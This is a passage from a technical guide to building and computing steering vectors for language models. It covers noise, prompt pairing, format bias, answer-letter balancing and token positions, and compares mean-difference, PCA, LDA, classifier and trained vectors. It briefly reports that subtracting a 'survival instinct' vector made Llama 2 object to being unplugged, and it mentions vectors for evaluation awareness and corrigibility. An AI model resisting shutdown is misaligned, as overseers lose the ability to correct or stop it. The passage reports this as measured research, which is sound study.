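A vector from few pairs is long mainly because of its errors, so the last column matters when choosing a coefficient. At a given coefficient c, the useful part of the push is c‖m‖ for any number of pairs, while the stray part is about cσ/√n. With more pairs, one can therefore use a larger coefficient before the stray part does much damage. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) reports a similar pattern. As the number of examples grew, the averaged difference between positive and negative activations shrank, yet steering improved. Vectors from small datasets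 did best at low coefficients, while those from larger datasets kept improving at higher ones, and text quality collapsed later. The published plot shows one behaviour, a vegan persona, so this is more an illustration of the formula than a test of it.

The 1/n scaling has firmer support in a related field. A concept activation vector is a direction that separates examples of a concept, such as stripes in an image, from randomly chosen examples. Wenkmann and Garreau (2025) prove in *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* that its variance falls in proportion to 1/N, where N is the number of random examples, whether the direction comes from a trained classifier or a difference of means. Their experiments on images, tables, text and mixed data approximately match this result.

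Their study kept the concept examples fixed and varied only the random ones, so the stable vector still depended on the particular concept examples. Some scores computed from the vector also kept varying after the vector had stabilized. One common score is the share of inputs on which a small step along the vector would raise the model's output. If the step has no effect on some inputs, a tiny change in the vector can make its effect on them positive or negative, so the score can keep varying however large N becomes.

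### Estimating the noise ratio, and the limits of the formula

The true mean m is unknown, so an experimenter has to estimate r from the differences. The simplest way is to average the cosine similarity between pairs of single differences, set the result equal to 1/(1 + r), and solve for r. An average of 0.09 gives r = 1/0.09 − 1, or about 10.

Directional agreement, the average cosine similarity between the single differences and the vector v computed from them, overstates how well the differences agree because v includes each of them. In the example with r = 10.1, ten differences would have an average cosine of about 0.43 with their own mean, but only 0.30 with m. Even ten differences with no common direction would have a cosine of about 1/√10, or 0.32, with their average. *Does a Shared Temperature Imply a Shared Angular Scale* (2026), a paper on contrastive training, derives the exact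 size of this effect for vectors of length 1 and shows that it shrinks in proportion to 1/n. With 250 pairs, the inflation in the example is less than 0.01.

Comparing lengths gives another estimate of the noise ratio r. When n is large, a single difference should be about √(1 + r) times as long as v. Braun measured this length ratio for 500 pairs from each of 36 behaviour datasets. It was close to 1 for behaviours that were easy to steer and higher for those that were hard. The noise ratio therefore depends on the behaviour and its dataset, so a sample large enough for one behaviour may be too small for another.

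The calculation is only illustrative, since real data break its assumptions. If a language model writes 500 questions from one template, many will be near-copies with similar errors, so averaging them will reduce the error only as much as averaging far fewer independent questions would. Real activations also vary much more in some directions than in others. If the errors concentrate in a few directions, they may not be perpendicular to m, and the cosine for a given sample can be well above or below the formula's value.

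A more basic problem is that the formula treats all variation between pairs as error. Some of it may be real, if the behaviour corresponds to different directions in different contexts. Robertson, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?*, measured how much the direction for a concept rotates from one question to another. Concepts with more rotation tended to need more tuning trials (a correlation of 0.44) and reach lower final steering scores (a correlation of −0.46). For such a concept, a thousand pairs would give a very precise value of m, but m would still be a compromise that suits few of the questions well.

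### Using the same prompts on both sides

In the formula, halving the noise ratio r has the same effect on the cosine as doubling the number of pairs n. The easiest way to lower r is to use the same prompts for the positive and negative examples, as CAA does.

Suppose that, across prompts, the activations on each side have variance s², and that the correlation between the positive and the negative activation for the same prompt is ρ. The variance of their difference is

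s² + s² − 2ρs² = 2s²(1 − ρ)

If the two sides use unrelated prompts, ρ is zero and the variance is 2s². If they share their prompts and ρ is 0.9, the variance is 0.2s², a tenth as large. So if r is 10 for shared prompts, it is 100 for unrelated ones. With a hundred pairs, the cosine would then be 0.95 for shared prompts and 0.71 for unrelated prompts, which would need a thousand pairs to reach 0.95.

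In an example with one-dimensional activations, a question about money has an activation of 12 with the positive answer and 10 with the negative one, while a question about food has activations of 5 and 3. The difference within each question is 2. Subtracting the food question's negative-answer activation from the money question's positive-answer activation would give 12 − 3 = 9, which mostly reflects the contrast between money and food.

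How the positive and negative activations are matched makes no difference to the final vector v. As Braun points out, the average of the paired differences equals the average positive activation minus the average negative activation. In the example, swapping the partners gives 12 − 3 = 9 and 5 − 10 = −5, and the average is still 2. Using paired prompts helps because both sides contain the same questions, so money and food contribute equally to both averages. Once the texts are fixed, the matching affects only the diagnostics. Shuffling the partners makes the individual differences much noisier, so the estimate of r would be far too high.

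Minimal pairs are the extreme case of this idea. *Cross-modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation* (2026) uses 100 pairs per concept in which only the last word differs, such as "a chef is happy" and "a chef is sad". Making the pairs more similar does not always help, because what matters is the ratio of the noise to the squared length of m, and a change that barely evokes the behaviour shortens m as well as reducing the noise.

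Every positive example also contains the word "happy" and every negative one contains "sad", so the average keeps the full difference between the two words themselves, including how common they are and which words usually follow them. Adding more sentences about chefs, teachers and coaches would not remove it. In CAA, the answer letters can swap sides from question to question, so their contribution cancels.

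### Errors that all pairs in a format share

An error of this kind is a shared bias: it is common to all examples of one prompt format or dataset, and averaging within that format or dataset does not remove it. Adding it to the statistical model takes one more term. For pair i in format k,

dₖᵢ = m + bₖ + eₖᵢ

Here bₖ is the bias of the format, and m is now the average over all the formats one might have used. If the experimenter divides N pairs equally among K formats, the final average contains only N/K pairs per format but K different biases. Suppose the biases are independent of one another and average to zero over all formats, and let t² be their average squared length divided by ‖m‖². By the same reasoning as before, the expected squared error of v, relative to ‖m‖², is

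t²/K + r/N

and the cosine with m is about 1/√(1 + t²/K + r/N). More pairs reduce only r/N. The other term, t²/K, depends on the number of formats alone.

With t² = 1 and r = 10, the cosines are as follows:

| Total pairs (N) | 1 format | 5 formats | 20 formats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.63 | 0.77 | 0.80 |
| 200 | 0.70 | 0.89 | 0.95 |
| 2,000 | 0.71 | 0.91 | 0.97 |

With 200 pairs, one format gives a cosine of 0.70 and five formats give 0.89. With one format, the cosine cannot exceed 1/√2, or 0.71, however many pairs the experimenter collects. Fifteen pairs spread over five formats give 0.73, slightly above that limit.

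The value t² = 1 is an assumption, but a plausible one, because with many pairs per format it implies a cosine of about 0.5 between the vectors from two formats, near the middle of the range that Braun and colleagues found. Within a single format, they found that resampling 200 to 500 examples gave vectors with a cosine above 0.99, so a vector can be almost perfectly repeatable and still depend heavily on its format. Some of the difference between formats probably reflects where the activation was read, since some formats end on the answer letter and others end just before it.

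Other data suggest smaller biases. *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) reports cosine similarities of 0.72 to 0.91 among vectors built from two question sets and a pooled set for one behaviour in Google's Gemma-3 12B. However, a vector from another set, taken at a very early layer, aligned with none of them.

Shared biases can also make two different behaviours look related. *Steering Follows Geometry, Not Labels* (2026) computed directions for emotions in a speech model from recordings of ten speakers. The directions for different emotions looked quite similar when all ten speakers contributed to each one. About a third of that similarity came from the voices rather than the emotions, and it disappeared when the directions being compared came from different speakers. More recordings of the same ten people would not have revealed this.

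Many datasets have a design that makes the two kinds of error easy to confuse. Robertson and colleagues, following an earlier method, used 5 pairs of contrasting prompts for each concept and applied each pair to the same 100 questions. This gives 500 activation differences, but only 5 framings and 100 questions. If each question also has a peculiarity that appears under every framing, with relative variance u², the squared error becomes

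t²/5 + u²/100 + r/500

where r now covers only what is specific to one framing of one question. With t² = 1 and both u² and r equal to 5, the three terms are 0.20, 0.05 and 0.01. Doubling the number of questions lowers the total from 0.26 to 0.23, while doubling the number of framings lowers it to about 0.16. Someone who put n = 500 into the simple formula would miss nearly all of the error.

Extra formats help to the extent that their biases differ. Five rewordings of a multiple-choice question all end in an answer letter, and five sets of questions from one language model may all share that model's style. Any bias they share counts only once, so K is then closer to 1 than to 5. A vector closer to m may not steer better, either, as the similar performance of Braun's formats suggests.

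Under these assumptions, variety of format can matter more than the number of pairs, roughly when the format term t²/K is larger than the sampling term r/N. This happens once there are more than r/t² pairs per format, which is ten when r = 10 and t² = 1. Beyond that point, adding a new format would reduce the error more than adding the same number of pairs to the existing formats.

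## Building the set of contrasting prompts

Averaging keeps whatever differs in the same way in every pair, so the main task in building the dataset is to ensure that only the target behaviour differs this way.

### Defining the behaviour and its opposite

A steering vector depends as much on the negative examples as on the positive ones, so both need to be defined. To compare steering with prompting, Panickssery and colleagues wrote a positive and a negative system prompt for each of their seven behaviours. The prompts for myopic reward are near opposites, since one describes a model that cares only about immediate reward and the other describes a farsighted model. For sycophancy, the positive prompt describes an agreeable assistant that makes others feel good, and the negative prompt describes one that thinks for itself and always tells the truth. These are not opposites, because an assistant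 can be both agreeable and truthful. A vector built from this contrast would point towards agreeableness and away from truthfulness, so adding it could make the model less accurate even when the user has expressed no opinion.

The negative answers can also differ in kind within one dataset. GPT-4 wrote two kinds of hallucination questions for the same paper. Some rest on a false assumption, for example that a magical map from Harry Potter helped bring the United States into the First World War, and the negative answer rejects the question. Others are valid questions, and the negative answer is the correct one. Subtracting a vector built from the first kind might make the model quicker to contradict the user, which has little to do with answering the second kind correctly.

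A behaviour's name can suggest the wrong sign for its vector. For the behaviour Panickssery and colleagues call survival instinct, the positive system prompt describes a model that doesn't care about survival, and the judge gives 10 points for complete comfort with being switched off. In their sample outputs, adding the vector made Llama 2 accept being unplugged, and subtracting it made the model object. Their survival-instinct scores, such as the rise from 0.35 to 0.63 in the larger model, therefore seem to measure acceptance of shutdown. Writing one sample answer for each side of the contrast before collecting data would prevent this confusion.

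### Choosing a format

Braun and colleagues compared seven formats, which they call prompt types. Each uses one or more of three elements: an answer appended to the question, an instruction that encourages or discourages the behaviour, and five sample questions with answers that do the same. Omitting all three would make the positive and negative prompts identical, so only seven of the eight possible combinations can be used.

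For corrigibility, the fullest positive prompt tells the model to accept changes to its goals, shows five questions with consenting answers, asks a new question and ends with the letter of the consenting answer. The negative prompt uses the opposite instruction, sample answers and final letter. Braun and colleagues used Llama 2 7B Chat and 36 behaviour datasets, and tested every vector on 500 questions without instructions, sample answers or an appended answer.

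The cosine similarities between vectors for the same behaviour depend on which types one compares:

| Types compared | Range of cosine similarity |
|---|---|
| Any two of the seven | 0.07 to 0.86 |
| Both with an appended answer | 0.25 to 0.86 |
| Both with an appended answer plus an instruction, sample answers or both | 0.61 to 0.86 |
| Both without an appended answer | 0.32 to 0.44 |

The lowest similarity within either main group is 0.25, so the 0.07 must come from comparing a prompt type that has an appended answer with one that doesn't. These types also differ in where the experimenter reads the activation. It comes from the answer token if there is an appended answer, when the model is preparing whatever follows. Otherwise it comes from the last token of the prompt, when the model is about to choose an answer. Braun and colleagues think these two tasks need different computations, so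 the lowest similarities probably reflect the reading position more than the wording.

No type was clearly best, but the choice can still matter. On the six datasets that were easiest to steer, Braun reports average effects of 2.12 to 3.15 logits, with 9.5% to 22.5% of test questions anti-steerable. If these ranges describe the different types, as they appear to, the worst type had more than twice as many anti-steerable questions as the best. On the six hardest datasets, some types lowered the average logit difference, and about half the questions were anti-steerable.

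Prompt types that work equally well on average can still fail on different questions. Across datasets, the results of many pairs of types had a correlation above 0.8. Across individual questions, the correlations were much more mixed, and the type with only sample answers correlated negatively with many of the others.

All these tests used one model and short answers to fixed options. Full replies are probably a better format for traits that appear mainly in longer text, such as a playful tone, but this experiment didn't test that. For multiple-choice behaviours, appending the answer is a reasonable default because it is simple and no other format did consistently better. Adding instructions makes the activation differences more consistent across pairs, which matters mainly when data are scarce.

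### Pooling formats and datasets

If no format is best, an experimenter could use several and average their vectors. Suppose that a and b are two vectors of length 1 with cosine similarity s. Their average has a squared length of (1 + 1 + 2s)/4, or (1 + s)/2, and its dot product with either vector is also (1 + s)/2. The cosine similarity between the average and each original is therefore

(1 + s)/2 ÷ √((1 + s)/2) = √((1 + s)/2)

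For the least similar types, s is 0.07 and the result is 0.73, an angle of about 43 degrees. For the most similar, s is 0.86 and the result is 0.96. So the average of two nearly perpendicular vectors is still fairly close in direction to both, but it is only 0.73 times as long as either and may need a larger coefficient.

The vectors' original lengths also affect the average. If a is three times as long as b and s is still 0.07, their plain average has a cosine of 0.95 with a and only 0.37 with b. Rescaling the vectors to the same length before averaging makes the formats count equally. Averaging all the pairs together doesn't correct for the difference in length, even with equal numbers of pairs from each format.

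The mixed correlations across questions give some reason to expect the pooled vector to steer better. If the effect of a small push is roughly linear, averaging two vectors also averages their effects on each question, so pooling would help most when the formats fail on different questions. Suppose that each format changes the logit difference by 1 on average, with a standard deviation of 2 across questions and a normal distribution. About 31% of the questions are then anti-steerable, similar to what Braun found. Averaging the vectors lowers this share to about 24% if the two formats' effects are uncorrelated, but only to about 30% if their correlation is 0.8.

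Two steering vectors can have a low or even negative cosine similarity and still have similar effects. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* compared the mean difference with a direction computed another way from the same 50 prompt pairs. Across five traits and two models, their cosine similarity ranged from −0.54 to 0.32, but the steered texts scored similarly. The paper's explanation is that much of a steering vector has no effect on the output, so two vectors can share the part that does and differ in the rest.

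However, the paper's measurements suggest that the rest is not entirely harmless. Adding a perpendicular vector of the same length as the steering vector moved the next-token logits 54 to 105% as much as steering did. The trait scores may have been too coarse to show this change, so similar scores are weak evidence that pooling has no side effects.

Braun's experiment doesn't test pooling because each of its vectors comes from a single prompt type. The sycophancy set that Panickssery and colleagues used combines two published collections, one on natural language processing and one on political views, and its vector did not raise sycophancy in the multiple-choice test. But they don't report a separate vector for each collection, so we can't tell whether mixing them did any harm. A direct test would keep the total number of pairs fixed, for example by comparing a vector built from 240 pairs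 in one format with a vector built from 40 pairs in each of six, and would measure both on a seventh format. Until such a test has been run for the behaviour in question, the main argument for pooling is the shared-bias model, in which biases that differ between formats partly cancel.

### Varying topics and wording

Within a format, every topic should appear on both sides of the contrast so that it cancels out, and the set should cover many topics so that the vector doesn't depend on how the behaviour appears in one of them. Published datasets can be narrower than their size suggests. The corrigibility prompt that Braun and colleagues print includes a question about whether the model consents to a slightly different but equally neutral objective, and another about replacing its core goal with one of equal helpfulness and danger. A vector built from hundreds of such questions may capture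 consent to a change of goals without affecting how the model responds when a user corrects a factual mistake.

*Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) uses a broader set of questions for character traits such as playful or acerbic. Its 240 questions cover opinions, ethics, technical explanations, everyday advice and reflection on one's own life, so that no single area dominates the activations. It uses the same questions for every trait, which is convenient, but a technical question may give the model little chance to be acerbic, and the resulting pair of prompts then adds mostly noise.

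Varying the wording means changing sentence structure as well as nouns. If every question begins "Would you rather", replacing "cake" with "money" leaves most of the wording the same. It helps to write some questions as direct requests, some as descriptions of a situation and some in the third person. If another language model writes the questions, the experimenter can ask it for one structure at a time and remove near-copies afterwards.

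### Balancing answer letters and other cues

Panickssery and colleagues use the term "letter clustering" when activations for the answers A and B form separate groups. They also looked for behavioural clustering, where activations for positive and negative answers form separate groups, and found it only from about a third of the way through the layers. For refusal in Llama 2 7B Chat, these groups were not visible at layer 9 and appeared suddenly at layer 10.

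If the positive answer is always A, the two kinds of clustering coincide, and the subtraction can't tell them apart. Suppose that activations have two dimensions. The behaviour adds 2 along the first, and ending on A instead of B adds 3 along the second. A pair with the positive answer at A then has the difference (2, 3), and a pair with the positive answer at B has (2, −3). Suppose also that one unit along the first dimension raises the logit of the positive answer by 1 relative to the other, and one unit along the second raises A by 1 relative to B. The vector and its effects then depend on the share of training pairs with the positive answer at A:

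| Positive answer at A | Vector | Cosine with the behaviour | Effect when the test answer is A | Effect when the test answer is B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | (2, 3) | 0.55 | +5 | −1 |
| 80% | (2, 1.8) | 0.74 | +3.8 | +0.2 |
| 60% | (2, 0.6) | 0.96 | +2.6 | +1.4 |
| 50% | (2, 0) | 1 | +2 | +2 |

When the positive answer is always A in the contrasting prompts, the vector mostly represents the letter and moves the model the wrong way on every test question whose positive answer is B. On a balanced test set, the average effect is +2 in every row, which hides the problem. If the positive answer is always A in the test set too, the worst vector appears to be the best, with an effect of +5. The experimenter should balance both the contrasting prompts and the test set, and report the results for A and B separately.

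Randomly choosing the letter of the positive answer for each question is enough for a large dataset but not for a small one. With n pairs, the imbalance is typically 1/√n of the letter effect, which is 22% for 20 pairs and 6% for 250. Assigning exactly half the positive answers to each letter avoids this. Another option is to use every question twice, with the answers in both orders, but the two copies still count as one question. Panickssery and colleagues randomised the letters in their tests of general knowledge and truthfulness, but they don't say how the letters are distributed in the datasets they used to build their vectors.

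Letters are the most obvious cue, but the wording of the answers can be one too. Singh and Chaudhary (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale*, used 204 existing prompts to find a direction for a model's awareness that it is taking a test. In their three printed sample questions, the positive answer is A twice and B once, but it is always "Yes". If the rest of the set follows this pattern, balancing the letters removes the preference for A but leaves a preference for agreeing. Corrigibility datasets have a similar problem when the positive answer always consents to something. Asking half the questions the other way round, for example whether the model objects to a change, makes "No" the positive answer for that half, so the difference between the two words cancels out.

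The same applies to the length of the answers, their tone, and whether they contain numbers or negations. Balancing everything is impractical, but an experimenter can check the cues that a simple program could detect. If always choosing the longer answer, or the one containing "not", finds the positive answer much more than half the time, the vector can encode that cue too.

### Choosing the token position

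The experimenter also has to decide which activation to record, since each prompt has one at every token. For an appended answer, Singh and Chaudhary used the closing parenthesis after the answer letter rather than the more obvious choice, the letter itself. The model has already processed the letter by that point. Another advantage is that the parenthesis is the same token in both copies, so the difference between "A" and "B" can reach it only through attention. Attention does carry that difference forward, so the letters still need balancing.

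Singh and Chaudhary switched to the parenthesis after finding that fixed indices often pointed to padding or end-of-sequence tokens. Programs usually process several prompts together and add meaningless padding tokens to the shorter ones to make them all the same length. If a program pads the end of a 40-token prompt to match a 46-token one, the last position holds padding in the shorter prompt and real text in the longer one. An end-of-sequence token, which marks the end of a text, can also follow the answer, and different models' prompt formats add different tokens there.

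As a result, no single index worked for all six of their models. The parenthesis was third from the end (index −3) in the three Gemma 3 models and Llama-3 8B, and second from the end (index −2) in the two Phi-3 models. Singh and Chaudhary don't report how much the correction changed their vectors. Using the wrong index is easy to miss because the program still produces a vector of the right size. The simplest safeguard is to print the token at the chosen position for several prompts of different lengths, and repeat this for each new model.

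With full replies, researchers commonly use either the activation at the last prompt token, which reflects the context before the model starts writing, or the average activation over the reply's tokens, which reflects what it then writes. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) uses both in its analysis of Qwen3-8B. The average depends less on any one word, but it includes many tokens that have little to do with the trait.

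Activations can be averaged in two ways, which can give quite different results. Suppose one reply has 10 tokens with an average activation of 4, and another has 190 tokens with an average of 1. Averaging within each reply first gives (4 + 1)/2 = 2.5. Averaging all 200 tokens together gives (40 + 190)/200 = 1.15, because most of the tokens come from the long reply. The first method is usually safer, since it gives each reply the same weight. With either method, a systematic difference in length between the positive and negative replies can become part of the vector.

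### Generating replies with contrasting instructions

Multiple-choice questions don't suit every trait, and writing full answers by hand is slow. An alternative is to have the model write both sides of each contrasting pair under opposite instructions. Chen, Arditi and colleagues introduced a widely used version in *Persona Vectors* (2025). According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), this version can start from just a plain-language description of the trait. Later papers use different numbers of prompts and questions but follow roughly the same steps.

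First, a language model turns the description into system prompts that encourage or discourage the trait. *Neural Transparency* (2025) and *The Assistant Axis* (2026) both use five contrasting pairs per trait, and *Persona Matters* (2026) uses five encouraging and five discouraging variants. The choice of model for this step seems to matter little. *PERSONA* (2026) tested several models for writing LLaMA-3-8B's system prompts and found that larger ones improved the average personality score only slightly.

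The target model then answers a set of questions under both kinds of system prompt. *Persona Matters* uses 20 questions. *Multi-Trait Subspace Steering to Reveal the Dark Side of Human-AI Interaction* (2026) uses 40 and randomly samples three replies to each. *Neural Transparency* collects 400 replies by combining every prompt with every question. *The Assistant Axis* collects 2,400 for each side of a trait, though these contain only five framings of the trait.

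Next, a second language model judges whether each reply follows its instructions. *Persona Matters* keeps replies that score at least 50 out of 100 for both the trait and coherence. *Neural Transparency* keeps positive replies above 50 and negative replies below 50. To reduce bias, it uses a judge from a different company than the model that wrote the prompts. The final vector is the average activation of the remaining positive replies minus that of the remaining negative ones, usually computed over the reply tokens only.

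This filtering can undo the balance between topics. Suppose that 10 of 20 questions are medical, and the model fails to show the trait on 6 of the medical ones. The positive side keeps 14 replies, of which 4 (29%) are medical, while the negative side keeps all 20, of which half are medical. The vector then points partly away from medicine. Dropping both replies to a question whenever either fails would keep the topics equal. *Neural Transparency* instead averages each side's remaining replies separately, so its topics match only if the judge removes similar questions from both sides.

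Models may also refuse to show a trait. *Anatomy of Post-Training* discards refusals but returns to the unfiltered set if fewer than five replies remain on either side, which happened only for "evil". If the refusals were on the positive side, that side must have consisted mostly of refusals, and the resulting vector might represent refusing an unpleasant instruction as much as being evil. Leaving the trait out would probably be better. *The Assistant Axis* takes a similar approach, keeping only traits with at least ten pairs whose scores differ by 50 points or more.

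A less obvious problem is that the instructions can remain in the context while the experimenter records the activations. *Anatomy of Post-Training* records them on the full conversation, including the system prompt. The activations on a playful reply can then reflect both its playfulness and the instruction to be playful. The experimenter could rerun the finished reply through the model without the system prompt and record the activations again. Comparing the steering vector built from these activations with the original one would show how much the instruction contributes.

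### Holding out questions

The experimenter should set some questions aside before computing the vector, because a test on the questions that produced it would show only that it fits them. Panickssery and colleagues did so, but they also used their 50 test questions per behaviour to choose the layer. This makes the reported effect slightly too favourable, because the best layer may have done better partly by chance. The error is probably small, since neighbouring layers also worked well and the same layers were best for most behaviours. Choosing the layer and coefficient on a third set of questions would avoid it.

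When many questions come from the same template, a random split puts near-copies of the training questions in the test set. It is better to split the data by topic or template and, if a question appears with its answers in both orders, to keep both versions on the same side of the split. This makes the test harder, but it better indicates how the vector will behave on new questions.

### A worked dataset for short-sighted choices

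The following design, invented here for illustration, applies these choices to myopic reward.

| Choice | Specification |
|---|---|
| Positive side | Takes a smaller reward that comes sooner |
| Negative side | Waits for a larger reward that comes later |
| Formats | Answer letter; yes or no; contrasting instructions without an answer; full written answer |
| Topics for the vector | Money, food, free time, health, study, gardening, business, housing |
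| Number of pairs | 8 for each topic in each format, 256 in total |
| Balanced cues | Which answer comes first; which contains the larger number; which is longer |
| Reading position | Closing parenthesis; the word "yes" or "no"; last prompt token; average over the answer |
| Questions for choosing settings | Two further topics, travel and repairs |
| Test questions | Two further topics, friendship and art, in all four formats and as open questions |

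The prompts vary three cues, each with two possible values, and every topic in every format includes each of the eight combinations once. In the yes-or-no format, the first cue is whether "yes" is the short-sighted answer, so half the questions ask whether the model would take the early reward and half ask whether it would wait.

A smaller reward usually comes with a smaller number, so a vector built from choices like 10 dollars today or 100 dollars next week will reflect both time and number. The experimenter can separate the two by including choices like 90 cents today or 5 dollars next week, where the smaller reward has the larger number. To keep answer length from becoming a cue, the experimenter can add neutral detail to either answer, such as how the money will arrive.

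The experimenter computes one vector from the 64 pairs in each format, rescales the four vectors to the same length and averages them. If the formats' biases are independent and each as large as the true direction, and the noise ratio is 10, their average should have a cosine similarity of roughly 0.88 with the true direction, compared with 0.70 for a vector computed from 256 pairs in one format. The true figures could be quite different, so it's worth checking the cosine similarities between the four vectors before averaging them.

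The test set should also include questions where both rewards arrive at the same time, such as 10 dollars or 100 dollars today. A vector for short-sightedness should have little effect on these. If it makes the model choose the 10 dollars, it encodes a preference for smaller rewards. Balancing within this design could not remove that preference, because the short-sighted answer is the smaller reward in all 256 training pairs.

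## Ways to compute one direction from many activations

Once an experimenter has recorded activations for both sides of a contrast, there are several ways to reduce them to one direction. The baseline is the mean difference:

v = (1/n) Σᵢ dᵢ

Here dᵢ is the activation difference of the i-th pair. As derived earlier, the mean of these differences is the constant shift that brings the negative activations closest to their positive partners. This method needs both positive and negative examples, and it fails when they also differ systematically in some irrelevant way. Other methods use the direction of greatest variation, the direction that best separates the positive and negative examples, or the direction that most changes the model's output.

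### Principal components

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction along which a set of vectors varies most. In Representation Engineering, a 2023 method by Zou and colleagues, the experimenter applies it to the activation differences:

w = the unit vector that maximises (1/n) Σᵢ [w · (dᵢ − d̄)]²

where d̄ is the mean difference. The expression is the variance of the differences along w, and the w that maximises it is the first principal component.

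The mean difference and the first principal component can be perpendicular. For example, four pairs might give the differences (1, 3), (1, −3), (1, 2) and (1, −2). The first coordinate represents the behaviour and is 1 in every pair. The second is a nuisance, such as a change of topic, and averages to 0, so the mean difference is (1, 0). The variance is 0 along the first axis and (9 + 9 + 4 + 4)/4 = 6.5 along the second, so the first principal component is (0, 1), the nuisance direction. PCA ignores the behaviour here because it changes by the same amount in every pair.

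Some programs don't subtract d̄ and instead maximise the average squared projection. In this example they still return (0, 1), because the average is 1 along (1, 0) and 6.5 along (0, 1). If the behaviour contributed 3 to every pair instead of 1, the averages would be 9 and 6.5. This uncentred version would then return (1, 0), while ordinary PCA would still return (0, 1). Roughly, the uncentred version works when the squared length of the mean exceeds the variance along every other direction. This can happen even in noisy data. For example, if the noise ratio is 10 and the noise is spread evenly over 100 directions, the variance along each direction is only a tenth of the mean's squared length.

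The sign of a principal component is also arbitrary, because w and −w capture the same variance. The experimenter has to check which of the two points toward the positive examples before adding it.

A second variant pools the activations from both sides and applies PCA to the activations themselves. If both sides have the same number of activations, each side's mean lies half the gap from the overall mean, so the gap adds a quarter of its squared length to the variance. For example, if the means are 2 apart, the gap adds a variance of 1, and if the topic of the questions has a variance of 5 along another axis, PCA returns the topic direction instead. This variant needs no labels except to choose the sign, but it works only when the behaviour is the largest source of variation in the data.

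*AxBench* tests two further versions. One uses only the positive activations and starts by subtracting their average, which removes whatever they all share, probably including much of the concept. The other, linear artificial tomography (LAT), pairs activations at random, scales the difference within each pair to length 1 and takes the first principal component of these differences. If there are as many positive activations as negative ones, about half of the pairs contain two activations from the same side, and their differences contain little of the intended contrast.

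### Data without a matched opposite

Some targets have no obvious opposite. An experimenter may have a collection of fairy tales, for example, but no idea what the corresponding non-fairy-tales should be. Ole Jorgensen and colleagues proposed mean-centring for such cases in 2023:

v = (average activation over the target texts) − (average activation over a general corpus)

The subtraction is necessary because activations are not centred on zero. If the general average is (10, 0) and the fairy-tale average is (10, 1), the fairy-tale average has a cosine of only 0.10 with (0, 1), the direction that distinguishes fairy tales. Subtracting the general average gives (0, 1).

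The resulting vector includes everything that sets the collection apart from the corpus. If the fairy tales are all old translations, the vector may make the model write archaic English as well. A comparison corpus of similar age and format would help avoid this. With a closely matched corpus, the method would become an ordinary mean difference.

The training data in *AxBench* come close to this design. The positive examples for each concept are replies by GPT-4o-mini that include it. The negative examples, shared by all concepts, are ordinary replies by the model to be steered. These answer different instructions, drawn from text, code and mathematics, even when the positive examples all come from one of those categories. The mean difference therefore also includes the difference in style between the two models and any difference between the instructions. Since much of this bias is the same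 for every concept, one could estimate it by averaging the vectors for many unrelated concepts, then subtract that average from each vector.

### Classifiers

Another approach is to train a classifier to distinguish positive from negative activations and use its weights as the steering vector. Logistic regression models the probability that an activation h is positive as

P(positive | h) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w · h + b)))

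and chooses the weights w and the constant b that make the correct labels most probable. It needs labelled examples but no matched pairs. Inference-Time Intervention, a method by Li and colleagues, uses a direction of this kind.

Logistic regression starts out close to the mean difference. Im and Li show that, for a classifier without the constant b whose weights start at zero, the first step of gradient descent gives

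w = (η/4) · (average positive activation − average negative activation)

where η is the step size. In later steps, examples that the classifier already gets right with confidence have little influence, so w moves towards whatever separates the difficult ones.

The length of w is also hard to interpret. A few hundred examples in a 4,096-dimensional space can almost always be separated perfectly, and lengthening w then keeps improving the fit. Without a penalty on the length of w, it depends mostly on when training stops. Li and colleagues therefore rescale the vector so that its length equals the standard deviation of the activations along its direction.

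Linear discriminant analysis (LDA) gives a similar direction in one calculation:

w = Σ⁻¹m

Here m is the difference between the two averages, and Σ is the covariance matrix within the two sides, which describes how much each coordinate varies and how the coordinates vary together. Multiplying by Σ⁻¹ reduces the weight of noisy directions. If both sides have normal distributions with the same covariance, no linear classifier makes fewer errors on balanced data than the best one using this direction.

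Suppose the averages differ by m = (1, 1) and that, within each side, the variance is 1 along the first axis and 9 along the second, with no correlation. LDA gives (1/1, 1/9), which has a cosine of 0.78 with the mean difference. It classifies about 70% of examples correctly, compared with 62% for the mean difference.

The LDA direction is worse at moving the negative average to the positive one. The closest it can get is a shift of about (1.10, 0.12), which covers the distance along the first coordinate but only an eighth of the distance along the second. LDA gives the second coordinate little weight because it is poor evidence of which side an example comes from, but that doesn't determine how much later layers use it. If the behaviour depends mainly on how later layers use the second coordinate, steering with the LDA direction will have little effect, even though it classifies examples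 better.

A classifier can use a coordinate that is unrelated to the behaviour. Suppose the first coordinate is the behaviour plus some noise and the second is the same noise alone. Subtracting the second from the first recovers the behaviour perfectly, so the best classifier has weights (1, −1). Adding this vector raises the first coordinate but also lowers the second, which the behaviour doesn't affect. The mean difference is (1, 0), so adding it changes only the first coordinate.

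*Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) applies this reasoning to sparse autoencoders. For each feature, the encoder has one direction for detecting it in an activation, and the decoder has another for rebuilding the activation. Jørgensen and Hansen steer with the decoder direction because the encoder direction may also contain terms unrelated to the feature.

LDA also needs the inverse of Σ, which doesn't exist when there are too few examples. For 4,096-dimensional activations, Σ has about 8.4 million distinct entries, and an estimate from only 500 examples can't be inverted. The usual remedy is to add a constant λ to the diagonal of Σ. As λ grows, the LDA direction approaches that of the mean difference.

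### Training a vector on a dataset

None of these methods checks what the vector does to the model's output. Gradient descent can optimise this directly, as in the earlier examples with one prompt and one reply. With a dataset, the experimenter sums the objective over all the examples:

maximise over v: Σᵢ Σₜ log P(yᵢₜ | xᵢ, yᵢ₁ … yᵢ,ₜ₋₁; v)

where xᵢ is the i-th prompt and yᵢₜ is the t-th token of its target reply. Anything that helps with only one reply now has less influence. Habits common to all the replies remain, including the style of the language model that wrote them.

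This language-modelling objective uses only replies that show the behaviour. Preference objectives also use an ordinary reply to the same prompt. Bi-directional preference optimisation (BiPO) trains a vector to make the target reply more probable, and the ordinary reply less probable, than in the unsteered model. It reverses the preference when the coefficient is negative. In *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models*, Wu, Yu and colleagues (2025) suspect that the comparison with the unsteered model keeps the steered model too close to its normal behaviour. For example, the unsteered model is very unlikely to mention the Golden Gate Bridge when replying to a programming question.

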